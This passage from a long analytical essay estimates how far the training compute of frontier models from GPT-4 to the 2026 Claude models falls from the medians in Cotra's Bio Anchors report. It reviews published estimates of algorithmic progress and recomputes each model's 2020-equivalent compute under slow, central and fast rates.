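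Outsiders had guessed that those runs used about 1e27 FLOP, twice as much as Grok 4. In a reply, Nesov uses a lower figure of about 3e26 FLOP for Fable 5.0 and suggests about 1.5e27 FLOP for a larger model whose pretraining Anthropic has postponed to January 2027. Nesov had previously expected a frontier model in 2027 to use 6e27 FLOP.

Nesov also lowered an estimate for the preceding models, the Claude Opus 4 series, from 3e26 FLOP to about 7.5e25. The earlier guess was based on Anthropic using the equivalent of 50,000 H100 chips with 8-bit numbers. Nesov now thinks that half as many chips with 16-bit numbers is more likely, and each change halves the total. Epoch AI's speculative estimate of 1.5e26 for the original Claude Opus 4 therefore looks high, and the lower half of its range, from 5e25 to about 1e26, is now more plausible.

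## How fast has algorithmic progress cut compute needs?

Cotra's medians apply to 2020 methods, but developers trained GPT-4 and Grok 4 with better ones. A fair comparison must account for algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. A run's 2020-equivalent compute is its physical FLOP multiplied by the factor by which compute needs have fallen since 2020. If a 2025 method needs a tenth as much compute as the best 2020 method, a run of 1e26 FLOP counts as 1e27.

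The gain from algorithmic progress is much less certain than the amount of physical compute. Published estimates range from about 1.3-fold to 60-fold a year, which compounds over five years to between half an order of magnitude and almost nine.

### What Cotra assumed

Cotra gave each hypothesis a halving time, the time it takes for the compute requirement to fall by half, and a limit on how far it could fall by 2100.

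| Hypothesis | Halving time | Reduction per year | Reduction from 2020 to 2025 | Total room | Median in 2020 and in 2100 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 years | 1.2-fold | 2.7-fold | 2 OOM | 1e28, 1e26 |
| Short horizon | 3 years | 1.3-fold | 3.2-fold | 2 OOM | 1e31, 3e29 |
| Genome | 3 years | 1.3-fold | 3.2-fold | 3 OOM | 3e33, 3e30 |
| Medium horizon | 2 years | 1.4-fold | 5.7-fold | 3 OOM | 3e34, 3e31 |
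| Long horizon | 2 years | 1.4-fold | 5.7-fold | 4 OOM | 1e38, 1e34 |
| Evolution | 2 years | 1.4-fold | 5.7-fold | 5 OOM | 1e41, 1e36 |

The hypotheses with the lowest requirements have the slowest progress and the least room. At constant rates, the room would last between 20 and 33 years. (The two medians for the short horizon hypothesis are only 1.5 OOM apart, although Cotra gives its room as about 2.)

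Cotra's main evidence on algorithmic progress came from image classifiers. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown retrained six leading open-source models from 2012 to 2019. They stopped each run when the model classified images as accurately as AlexNet, the leading model of 2012, and counted the FLOP used. EfficientNet-B0, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, and the trend across the six models was that the compute needed halved about every 16 months. Hernandez and Brown also noted that the time commercial software took to solve optimization problems on fixed hardware had halved about every 13 months for 21 years.

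Cotra knew of only one other systematic study, Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), which mostly predates the deep learning boom. Cotra did not examine it in detail, but a researcher who knew the results told her that they fit halving times of 13 to 36 months.

Cotra then assumed slower progress than Hernandez and Brown had found, for two reasons. First, image classification is a narrow task with a simple score that large groups of researchers can work directly on improving. Nobody has trained a transformative model, so the compute needed to train one can fall only indirectly, when improvements made for image classifiers or language models carry over. Second, a transformative model may need several partly separate abilities, such as vision, language and motor control, and halving its training compute might take progress on all of them.

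She wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in this adjustment, and that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model. Without the adjustment, the 16-month halving time would have cut compute requirements 13-fold between 2020 and 2025, instead of 3-fold to 6-fold.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on the report, also blames the choice of task. By 2019, matching AlexNet was easy, and researchers had already found the big savings. Frontier models are trained for harder tasks, where more savings remain. On this view, Cotra should have raised the rate from Hernandez and Brown instead of lowering it.

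### Fitting a trend to past language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, produced the estimate that most later work starts from. They began with a scaling law, an equation that predicts a language model's loss from its size and its data:

**L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β**

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with infinite parameters and data, and the other letters are constants. To include time, they replaced N and D with "effective" parameters and data, which grow exponentially over time even if the physical numbers stay the same. A later model then has a lower predicted loss than an earlier model of the same size trained on the same amount of data.

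Training compute is proportional to parameters times data (N × D), so their growth rates add. If effective parameters and effective data each doubled every 17 months, effective compute would double every 8.5 months.

Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of this equation on some 230 models published between 2012 and 2023. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold reduction each year that people usually round to threefold. The 95% confidence interval is about 5 to 14 months, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. The estimate covers only pretraining.

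The interval probably understates the uncertainty, because the equation treats every developer in a given year as equally skilled. The developers who buy the most compute may also have the best methods, and the two effects are hard to separate statistically. The economist Parker Whitfill showed that this could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of the estimate. Anson Ho, the study's first author, calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. With updated data, the study's interval also widens to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year.

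### Inferring progress from benchmark scores

Loss on a fixed text is a poor guide to what recent models can do, and individual benchmarks last only a year or two before the best models reach the maximum score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Models that had taken several of the same benchmarks served as links between the rest. Each model received a single capability score, C, which they related to its training compute, F:

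**C = k × ln(F) + b**

Here k is the capability gained from more compute, and b is the quality of the methods, which rises as methods improve. To estimate k, the team needed models that differed in compute but not in method. They had enough data for three such families, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

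The estimate rests on only twelve models, a weak basis for such an important number. The first two Llama families imply progress of about fivefold and fourfold a year, but Llama 3.1 implies twentyfold. Llama 3.1 has a lower k, meaning compute contributed less to capability, so the equation attributes more of the overall improvement to better methods. Including statistical error, the range across the families is 1-fold to 50-fold. When the team followed the models with the best methods at each date, rather than the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to ninefold, with a range of 3-fold to 40-fold.

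A more direct approach is to pick a level of capability and track the least compute that any model has needed to reach it. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that this minimum fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025, including post-training. The estimate is for developers catching up with the leader, who can distill a larger model whose compute the usual accounting leaves out. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of its teacher's performance using 3% of the training compute.

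This approach can also produce absurd results when there are few models to compare. In an example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out in 2025 about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. If compute needs kept falling fivefold every month, they would fall about 240-million-fold in a year. The gap arose because xAI and OpenAI used different methods at the same time.

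Ho reviewed this literature in early 2026 and made a best guess that algorithmic progress, including post-training, cuts compute needs tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Ho finds that rate hard to believe over longer periods. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at tenfold a year it would be about a million times more efficient. The two designs don't differ enough to make so large a gain obvious.

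### Which inventions saved the compute?

Trend lines can't show where the savings came from. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources experimentally in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They put the gain estimated by Ho and colleagues at 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, and tried to reproduce it using known inventions.

They started with a small transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, and reversed one improvement at a time, a procedure known as ablation. For each version, they measured the compute it took to reach the same loss. Most of the savings were small:

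- A better arrangement of the steps that keep signals within a stable range saved a factor of 1.87.
- The AdamW optimizer, which adjusts the parameters during training, saved a factor of 1.67 over a simpler one.
- Rotary encodings, which represent the position of each word in a text, saved a factor of 1.44.
- A newer activation function, the operation that each artificial neuron applies to its input, saved a factor of 1.17.
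- Different schedules for the size of the training steps changed the result by less than 5%.

The separate savings from four of the changes multiply to a factor of 3.55, but when the team reversed all four at once, the difference was only a factor of 1.33. The researchers compare reversing a single change to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which would run worse than a real Model T because its other parts don't fit the old engine. The test therefore exaggerates how much the new engine contributed.

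They also included the move to transformers from long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), an older design that processes text one word after another. With that change included, multiplying the individual savings gave 21.7, while the measured total was 7.9. They did not test better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, or models that use only some of their parameters for each token. Including published estimates for these three brought the total to about 76, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

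### A gain that grows with scale

The team's explanation for most of the missing factor is that some inventions save more compute in larger runs. To test this, they trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes, up to about 20 and 29 million parameters. They then fitted a curve to each design's excess loss, the part above the minimum that no model can beat. With C as training compute, the results were:

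- LSTM: excess loss = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)
- Modern transformer: excess loss = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

The small difference between the exponents has large effects. Ten times more compute cuts a transformer's excess loss by a factor of 10^0.093, or 1.24. An LSTM needs 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24, times more compute for the same improvement. The transformer's advantage therefore grows by a factor of 24/10, or 2.4, with every tenfold increase in its compute. In the experiments, the advantage was 7.9-fold at a loss that the transformer reached with about 1e15 FLOP, and 29-fold at a loss that took it about 3e16 FLOP.

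Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these curves to 1.3e22 FLOP, their figure for the compute of notable models in 2023. They estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. The switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. With a second scale-dependent change, a better balance between model size and data, the two together account for 88%.

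Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, so Cotra's 2020 requirement already assumes it. If nobody had improved on transformers after 2020, and developers had only scaled them up from 1e23 FLOP, roughly the compute of GPT-3, to 1e26, their advantage over LSTMs would have grown by a factor of 2.4 × 2.4 × 2.4, or about 14. A study that used LSTMs as its baseline would report this as fourteenfold algorithmic progress, but none of it would lower the 2020 requirement. The team gives a similar example, in which the same series of models improves by 63% a year measured against LSTMs and not at all measured against ordinary transformers.

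This is a good reason not to apply the threefold rate for 2012 to 2023 directly to the years after 2020. The exact totals are less reliable because they come from extrapolating small experiments by about five orders of magnitude. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, the total of 3,360 could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves fixed at a point inside the experimental range. An earlier version of the paper, which extrapolated to 1e23 FLOP, reported a total of more than 20,000.

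Scale-dependence cannot explain all of the progress either. Epoch AI points out that models improved greatly in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute. Better data is a more likely reason for the improvement.

### Progress measured from about 2020

The better balance between model size and data came after 2020. That year, OpenAI researchers published a rule, named after first author Jared Kaplan, that put most additional compute into larger models. In 2022, DeepMind found that size and data should grow about equally, and trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate it. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the resulting compute saving, which gives a factor of 3.7 at 1.3e22 FLOP, about 7 at 1e23 and about 60 at GPT-4's 2e25.

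The last figure is probably far too high for this purpose. Ho and colleagues estimated a saving of two to four times for the frontier models at the time. The formula also assumes that developers follow the Kaplan rule however large their training runs become. Under that rule, a tenfold increase in parameters comes with only 2.3 times as much data. Cotra's own formula calls for about six times as much, which is closer to Chinchilla's tenfold increase, so her compute requirement already includes part of the correction.

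Several researchers have measured progress from a baseline close to 2020, though only on small models. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) reports that the inventions in the ablation study imply a gain of just 2.85-fold from 2019 to 2023, or 1.3-fold a year. The same article analyzes the NanoGPT speedrun, an open competition to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. Contestants document every record, so the savings are easy to follow. Measured from GPT-2, they come to about 1.6-fold a year between 2019 and 2026. Some of the winning tricks work only on small models, so this rate may overstate progress on larger ones. However, the contest keeps the training data fixed, so the rate excludes gains from better data and better use of it. Adding a rough estimate of those gains raises the rate to 2.2-fold a year.

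In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han trained models with up to 1e19 FLOP, combining published training recipes and public text datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Moving from 2019 data to 2025 data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and moving from GPT-2's recipe to a 2025 recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. Both changes together cut it by a factor of about 15, well short of the factor of 44 that multiplying the two savings would give. The combined reduction works out to 1.57-fold a year, with an error of less than 0.1 either way.

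These experiments may understate progress because they omit many improvements. Patel and Han used only public recipes and data, with no synthetic text or material from paid experts. They also note that many inventions since 2019 keep large runs from breaking down, which doesn't help small runs. But the experiments could instead overstate progress, because careful data filtering may help small models more than large ones. It is also debatable whether better data should count as algorithmic progress, since Cotra's 2020 requirement assumes that the developer has suitable data.

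Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, estimates a similar rate from the cost of matching a single model, GPT-2. Nanochat, a small program by researcher Andrej Karpathy, does this for $73, about 600 times less than GPT-2 cost in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this reduction might consist of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 2.5 from using the hardware more efficiently, 5 from better learning algorithms and 8 from better data. Only the last two reduce the FLOP required, together by a factor of 40, or 1.7-fold a year.

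Byrnes, who disclaims any expertise in training language models, believes that, apart from the transformer and its correct tuning, core algorithms have cut compute needs less than tenfold since 2018. The reply *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* compares families of models released since 2021 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, and reports a more than tenfold saving in compute without distillation or synthetic data.

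People inside the companies report faster progress. Dario Amodei guessed in 2025 that algorithms were improving about fourfold a year, up from 1.68-fold in a paper his team published in 2020. Byrnes suspects that the fourfold estimate partly counts hardware twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, its utilization drops from 60% to 40%, and its engineers bring it back to 60%. The company may call that a 1.5-fold gain from better algorithms. But training still needs the same number of FLOP, so this gain shouldn't count toward 2020-equivalent compute.

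There are also rumors of tenfold yearly gains. Scale-dependence probably doesn't inflate these by much, as Davidson (2026) argues with a hypothetical example in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* In it, a company trains a model with 3e25 FLOP in 2026 and calculates that its 2025 methods would have needed 1e26 FLOP to match it, a gain of about 3.3. If the company had held compute at the 2025 level of 1e25 FLOP, the gain might have been 2.5. The two gains differ modestly because compute grew only threefold between the measurements, whereas a comparison with LSTMs includes years of growth. This argument depends on Davidson's guess about how companies measure their progress, since none has published the data.

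### The gain from reasoning training

The experiments on small models cover only pretraining, so they miss the gain from reasoning training. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that gain by comparing OpenAI's o1 with GPT-4o. It uses the usual relationship between pretraining compute and test scores to estimate that GPT-4o would have needed roughly ten times as much pretraining compute to match o1 on three tests of science and mathematics.

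Epoch AI illustrates the saving with a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, the same $2 million of post-training would give equal performance after only $20 million of pretraining. The tenfold reduction in pretraining cost is a rough estimate because it is based on limited data and varies with the benchmark.

This is a one-time gain, not an annual rate, so estimates of 2020-equivalent compute should include it once and only for reasoning models. It applies to pretraining compute, not total compute. A model with 4e25 FLOP of pretraining and very little post-training would count as 4e26 FLOP before any other adjustment. If the developer had to use another 4e25 FLOP for post-training to get the same result, the total would be 8e25 FLOP and the gain per FLOP would be only fivefold.

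Part of the gain also comes from inference compute. Ho and Berg, who estimated the gain, suggest that about half of it comes from the training itself. If that means half on a logarithmic scale, training accounts for a factor of about three. Cotra's concern about narrow benchmarks applies here too, because reasoning training is best suited to mathematics problems with known answers.

The MIRI estimate and Ho's best guess of tenfold a year already include the gain from reasoning models, and the estimates from benchmark scores partly include it. Multiplying any of them by another ten for reasoning models would count the same gain twice.

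### Slow, central and fast rates

No single measurement settles the rate, so a comparison with Cotra's ranges needs at least three.

| Rate | Reduction per year | Reduction from 2020 to 2025 | In OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumptions | 1.2-fold to 1.4-fold | 3-fold to 6-fold | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| Slow | 1.6-fold | 10-fold | 1.0 |
| Central | 3-fold | 240-fold | 2.4 |
| Fast | 10-fold | 100,000-fold | 5.0 |

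The slow rate comes from the small pretraining experiments with a 2019 baseline. It leaves out reasoning training, so it suits readers who doubt that gains on mathematics tests would carry over to a transformative model.

The central rate of threefold a year includes reasoning training. Five years at 1.6-fold a year give a factor of about 10, and reasoning training multiplies that by another 10. The total factor of 100 is equivalent to 2.5-fold a year, and the central rate is somewhat higher to allow for private data and for savings that appear only in large runs. It matches the older estimate for 2012 to 2023 partly by coincidence, since that estimate included the switch to transformers and left out reasoning. The central rate is probably too high for models released before late 2024, such as GPT-4.

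The fast rate extends Ho's best guess for recent years back to 2020. It is a high-end case because most of the evidence for such rapid progress comes from 2023 or later and includes results from followers who learned from larger models.

Even the central rate conflicts with the limits Cotra set. She assumed that algorithmic progress would cut compute requirements by at most 2 orders of magnitude by 2100 under the lifetime and short horizon hypotheses. At threefold a year, progress would pass that limit in a little over four years. Either the limits were too low, or some of the measured savings would not apply to a transformative model.

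## Where do frontier models fall in the report's ranges?

Before any adjustment for better algorithms, no model from 2023 to 2025 reached even Cotra's lowest median, 1e28 FLOP for the lifetime hypothesis. GPT-4's training took 2.1e25 FLOP, which is about 20 times the 1e24 that a human brain performs by age 32 but about 1/480 of that median. Grok 4's took about 5e26 FLOP, or about 1/20 of the median.

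The other medians are much further away. Grok 4 is 4.3 OOM below the short horizon median, 6.8 below genome, 7.8 below medium horizon, 11.3 below long horizon and 14.3 below evolution. Grok 3's distances are almost the same, and GPT-4 is 1.4 OOM further from every median.

Epoch AI had made a similar comparison in advance by extrapolating from data up to 2022. It projected that the largest run of 2025 would use about 8e25 FLOP, with an upper bound of 1.4e26, both below all six medians. Grok 4 used about six times the projected amount and was still below all six. Epoch AI expected a run to pass the lowest median around August 2030, again without counting algorithmic progress. If the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 4, one would pass 1e28 FLOP around the middle of 2027. But in September 2026, more than a year after Grok 4's release, Epoch AI still listed it as the largest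 known run.

A model can also be well inside a range but below its median. Cotra published no percentiles, but her adjustment for compute that companies could already afford allows a rough estimate for the lifetime hypothesis. She removed all the probability below 1e23 FLOP and a share of the probability between 1e23 and 1e27 FLOP, with that share falling to zero at 1e27. This removed about 30% of the distribution.

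Before the cut, the median of the lifetime distribution was 1e27. Afterward, about 20 of the remaining 70 percentage points, or 29%, were below 1e27. If the original probability was spread evenly between 1e23 and 1e27, Grok 4 is at about the 24th percentile of the lifetime range and GPT-4 is at about the 10th. So if the lifetime hypothesis is right, there was roughly a one in four chance that Grok 4's compute would be enough with 2020 methods.

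### What the gap consists of

The gap to the short horizon median is mostly a difference in the size of the models and the amount of data. This is easiest to see with a rule of thumb from DeepMind's Chinchilla work, which is to train on about 20 tokens for each parameter. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so for a model with N parameters:

**Training FLOP = 6 × N × 20N = 120 × N²**

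Cotra's median for a transformative model is 3e14 parameters. By this rule, it would need 6e15 tokens and about 1.1e31 FLOP, which is almost exactly her short horizon median. Under the same rule, a 5e26 FLOP run would train a model with about 2e12 parameters on 4e13 tokens. By this estimate, the largest models of 2025 had roughly 1/150 of the parameters and training data of Cotra's median model. Together, these two factors make a compute gap of about 22,000 times, or 4.3 OOM.

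The 2e12 figure is an illustration, since xAI has not published Grok 4's size. Developers also depart from the rule. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, was trained on 39 tokens per parameter. Part of any recent model's compute goes to post-training, which the rule doesn't describe. The figure also counts only the parameters a model uses for each token. A model that stored eight parameters for each one it used would have 1.6e13 in total, just inside the range of 1e13 to 1e17 that Cotra thought plausible.

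The match with the short horizon median is partly a coincidence, because Cotra assumed less data per parameter and more computation per data point. Her formula multiplies three quantities, one of which is FLOP per subjective second. At two FLOP per parameter per token and about five tokens per subjective second, the same illustrative model, with 2e12 parameters, performs about 2e13 FLOP per subjective second. That is about 20 times her figure for a mouse's brain and a fiftieth of her figure for a human's.

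| Input to the formula | Illustrative 2025 model | Cotra's central value, short horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per subjective second | 2e13 | 1e16 | 500 |
| Data points | 1.2e13 | 6.5e14 | 55 |
| Horizon, in subjective seconds | 1 | 32 | 32 |
| Product: training FLOP | 2.4e26 | 2e32 | 900,000 |

The first product is about half of Grok 4's estimated compute, so a formula from 2020 roughly reproduces the compute used to train a model of this size in 2025. The second is about 20 times higher than Cotra's reported short horizon median, because she combined whole distributions rather than central values. The split is therefore approximate, with about three quarters of the gap, in orders of magnitude, due to model size and the accompanying data, and a quarter due to horizon length.

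For a model of the same size, the medium horizon hypothesis requires 1,000 times as much training compute as the short horizon hypothesis, and the long horizon hypothesis requires a million times as much. If the long horizon hypothesis is right, a developer could build a model as large as the report assumed and still use several orders of magnitude too little compute.

### Adjusting for algorithmic progress once

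Better algorithms narrow all these gaps. An analyst can account for them by lowering the requirement each year, as Cotra did in her forecast, or, equivalently, by keeping the 2020 requirement fixed and adjusting the model's compute upward. Epoch AI takes the second approach in its own forecasting model, which compares a fixed requirement with "effective FLOP", a measure like 2020-equivalent compute.

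If compute needs fall threefold a year, the short horizon median to compare with Grok 4 is lower by a factor of 3^5, or 243, in mid-2025 than in mid-2020, when Cotra wrote.

- Lowering the requirement turns 1e31 FLOP into 4.1e28, which is 82 times Grok 4's physical 5e26.
- Raising the model's compute turns 5e26 FLOP into 1.2e29, which is 82 times below the original 1e31.

Doing both would count five years of progress twice. The comparison would then be between 1.2e29 and 4.1e28, and Grok 4 would appear to have passed the short horizon median by a factor of three.

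The table below adjusts for algorithmic progress by raising the models' compute and keeping Cotra's medians fixed. It uses her own rates of progress, which differ between hypotheses, and three rates based on later measurements.

| 2020-equivalent compute (FLOP) | GPT-4, March 2023 | Grok 3, February 2025 | Grok 4, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 2.1e25 | 4.6e26 | 5e26 |
| Cotra's rates, 1.2-fold to 1.4-fold a year | 4e25 to 5e25 | 1.1e27 to 2.2e27 | 1.3e27 to 2.8e27 |
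| Slow, 1.6-fold | 7e25 | 4e27 | 5e27 |
| Central, 3-fold | 4e26 | 7e28 | 1.2e29 |
| Fast, 10-fold | 1e28 | 1.8e31 | 5e31 |

At the central rate of algorithmic progress, GPT-4 counts as about 4e26 FLOP, or 1/25 of the lifetime median. Grok 4 counts as 1.2e29 FLOP, which is 12 times the lifetime median but nearly 2 orders of magnitude below the short-horizon median. Between the two releases, physical compute grew 24-fold and the adjustment for better algorithms grew 13-fold, so algorithms contributed almost as much to the increase as larger training runs did.

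These figures are slightly too high because they include progress up to each model's release, while developers settle on their methods before training begins. If xAI fixed Grok 4's methods six months before release, the central figure would be 7e28 instead of 1.2e29.

The next table shows how far Grok 4 is from each median, in OOM. A minus sign means Grok 4 is below the median. The last column gives the constant yearly rate of algorithmic progress that would have brought Grok 4 to the median by mid-2025.

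| Hypothesis and median (FLOP) | No adjustment | Cotra's rate | Slow | Central | Fast | Rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, 1e28 | −1.3 | −0.9 | −0.3 | +1.1 | +3.7 | 1.8-fold |
| Short horizon, 1e31 | −4.3 | −3.8 | −3.3 | −1.9 | +0.7 | 7-fold |
| Genome, 3e33 | −6.8 | −6.3 | −5.8 | −4.4 | −1.8 | 23-fold |
| Medium horizon, 3e34 | −7.8 | −7.0 | −6.8 | −5.4 | −2.8 | 36-fold |
| Long horizon, 1e38 | −11.3 | −10.5 | −10.3 | −8.9 | −6.3 | 180-fold |
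| Evolution, 1e41 | −14.3 | −13.5 | −13.3 | −11.9 | −9.3 | 720-fold |

Grok 4 is 1.9 OOM below the short horizon median, but still well inside that range. If both distributions are roughly bell curves with standard deviations of 3 to 4.5 OOM, 1.2e29 FLOP is between the 26th and 34th percentiles of the short horizon range and between the 4th and 11th percentiles of the medium horizon range. When all the hypotheses are combined using Cotra's weights, roughly a tenth of her total probability is below 1.2e29 FLOP, compared with about 3% below Grok 4's physical compute. The exact percentages depend on the assumed shape of the curves, but the two amounts are clearly different and both far below half.

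### The ceiling on algorithmic progress

At threefold a year, algorithmic progress would have reached Cotra's limit of 2 orders of magnitude for the lifetime and short horizon hypotheses by late 2024, before xAI released Grok 3. At her own rates, it would have reached that limit in the early 2040s. The threefold rate would have reached her limit of 3 orders of magnitude for the genome and medium horizon hypotheses in October 2026.

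Keeping the limit makes little difference to the 2025 placements at the central rate. Grok 4's compute would be multiplied by 100 instead of 243, giving 5e28 FLOP. That is still five times the lifetime median, but 200 times below the short horizon median instead of 82 times. At the fast rate, the limit determines whether Grok 4 exceeds the short horizon median, because it is five times above without the limit and 200 times below with it. Anyone who thinks that a 2025 model already had enough 2020-equivalent compute for the short horizon hypothesis therefore has to reject the limit and accept a rate of at least sevenfold a year.

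The limit on how far progress can reduce the compute requirement may have been too low. It was based on little research, and the lifetime hypothesis suggests that further reductions are possible. Two OOM below that hypothesis's median is 1e26 FLOP, which is still a hundred times the computation in a human childhood. A network that starts without a child's inborn expectations may always need more than 1e24 FLOP, but that is no reason to expect progress to stop at 1e26.

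A reader could also keep the limit but doubt the measured rate, because some of the measured savings might not apply to a transformative model. The 2020 requirement already assumes suitable data, which produced the larger saving in Patel and Han's experiments. Reasoning training accounts for about half of the central estimate in OOM, and its gains may not extend beyond mathematics. A reader who discounts both would use something like the slow rate, which would not reach 2 OOM of savings until 2030. At that rate, Grok 4 would count as about 5e27 FLOP, half the lifetime median.

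The fast rate may also have been real but temporary. If nothing comparable to reasoning training follows, progress after 2025 falls back toward the slow rate, and total progress by 2100 might exceed 2 orders of magnitude without being enormous. This would change forecasts for later decades but not the figures for 2025.

The limit seems the most likely of these to be wrong. The best models kept improving after 2024 with little growth in training compute, which would be hard to explain if algorithms could not be improved further. This argument is weaker for a transformative model than for current benchmark tasks, because nobody has measured progress toward a transformative model.

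### Which placements survive the errors

Errors in the models' compute matter less than errors in the rate. Estimates of Grok 4's training compute run from about 1e26 to 1e27 FLOP, a spread of one order of magnitude, but its positions under the slow and fast rates are four orders of magnitude apart.

Grok 4's physical training compute is clearly below every median in the report. Epoch AI estimates, from company statements that are often vague, that xAI used 246 million H100 chip-hours. At 40% of the chips' peak speed with 16-bit numbers, that comes to 3.5e26 FLOP. Even full speed throughout, which no developer achieves, would give only 8.9e26 FLOP, or twice that with 8-bit numbers. Reaching 1e28 FLOP would have taken several times more chips or a run several times longer.

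After adjustment for algorithmic progress, Grok 4 passes the lifetime median if algorithms improved more than 1.8-fold a year. That threshold rises to 2.5-fold if its physical compute was only 1e26 FLOP, so Grok 4 passes at the central rate across the whole range of compute estimates. At the slow rate, it passes only if it used close to 1e27 FLOP. GPT-4 is more clearly below the lifetime median. To reach it, algorithms would have had to improve tenfold a year from 2020 to 2023, which is faster than nearly every estimate for those years.

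Grok 4 reaches the short horizon median only if algorithmic progress was at least about sixfold to tenfold a year, depending on which compute figure is right. Most estimates for the period as a whole are lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three, in which the compute needed halves every 8, 6 and 7.5 months. Over five years, these rates multiply Grok 4's compute by about 180, 1,000 and 260. The results range from 9e28 to 5e29 FLOP, all between the lifetime and short horizon medians.

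MIRI's much higher catch-up rates, 16-fold and 60-fold a year, cover only 2023 to 2025. A fair test therefore uses threefold a year until mid-2023 and MIRI's rates for the next two years. At 16-fold, Grok 4 comes to 3.5e30 FLOP, still only a third of the short horizon median. At 60-fold, it comes to 4.9e31 FLOP, nearly the same as the fast case in the table.

Grok 4 remains below the medium horizon median in all of these cases. It passes that median only at the extreme end of the widest published interval for the halving time, Ho and colleagues' 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. A halving every 22 months for five years would leave Grok 4 below the lifetime median, while a halving every two months would lift it to 5e35 FLOP, above the medium horizon median but still below the long horizon and evolution medians. The two-month rate implies a billionfold gain since 2020. A training run the size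 of AlphaStar's, 1e23 FLOP by 2020 methods, would then have needed only 1e14 FLOP in 2025, which a single H100 can perform in a fraction of a second.

All of these figures come from applying an average rate to a particular model, which adds further error. Ho and colleagues warn that savings vary with the scale of the model, and some developers have better methods than others. GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4 but used about 1e26 FLOP, roughly a fifth as much compute. Models with the same performance have the same 2020-equivalent compute by definition, but the central rate gives about 2.6e28 FLOP for GPT-5 and 1.2e29 for Grok 4.

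Either xAI's methods were behind the trend or OpenAI's were ahead of it, and the measured rates aren't enough to determine which. Both models belong at about 2.6e28 if xAI was behind, which is only 2.6 times above the lifetime median and 2.6 OOM below short horizon, or at about 1.2e29 if OpenAI was ahead. This uncertainty of 0.7 OOM applies equally to the most capable and the largest models of 2025, and it doesn't move any of them across a median.

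### A run of 1e26 FLOP in 2026

xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in Epoch AI's data trained with more than 1e26 FLOP. Extrapolating the trend, Epoch AI expected around 30 such models by the start of 2027. But most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 1e26 FLOP, so that is a reasonable upper figure for many of the year's best models.

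In physical compute, such a run is further from Cotra's medians than Grok 4 was, 100 times below lifetime and 5 OOM below short horizon. For a release in mid-2026, six years after the report, the adjustment gives:

| Rate | 2020-equivalent compute (FLOP) | Distance from lifetime median (OOM) | Distance from short horizon median (OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's own | 3e26 for lifetime, 4e26 for short horizon | −1.5 | −4.4 |
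| Slow | 1.7e27 | −0.8 | −3.8 |
| Central | 7e28 | +0.9 | −2.1 |
| Central, with the 2 OOM limit | 1e28 | 0 | −3.0 |
| Fast | 1e32 | +4.0 | +1.0 |

At the central rate, the 2026 run has 7e28 FLOP of 2020-equivalent compute, less than Grok 4's 1.2e29. That can't be right for a model that advanced the frontier a year later. Surpassing Grok 4 with a fifth of its physical compute required methods more than five times better. xAI's methods were probably behind the trend in 2025, which would explain part of the discrepancy. If Grok 4 was at the lower figure of 2.6e28, a model at 7e28 a year later is an ordinary threefold improvement. If Grok 4 was at 1.2e29 and the best developers improved threefold from there, a 1e26 run of mid-2026 would count as about 3.6e29.

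On these two readings, the 2026 run falls 1.4 to 2.1 OOM below the short horizon median, about where Grok 4 falls in the ranges. The year's largest runs may have been closer. Outsiders had guessed that Anthropic's biggest models used about 1e27 FLOP, although later estimates are lower. At the central rate, a run of that size would count as 7e29 FLOP, one-fourteenth of the short horizon median. On the more favorable reading, it would count as about 3.6e30 FLOP, just over a third of the median.

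## Was the report's late forecast caused by its ranges?

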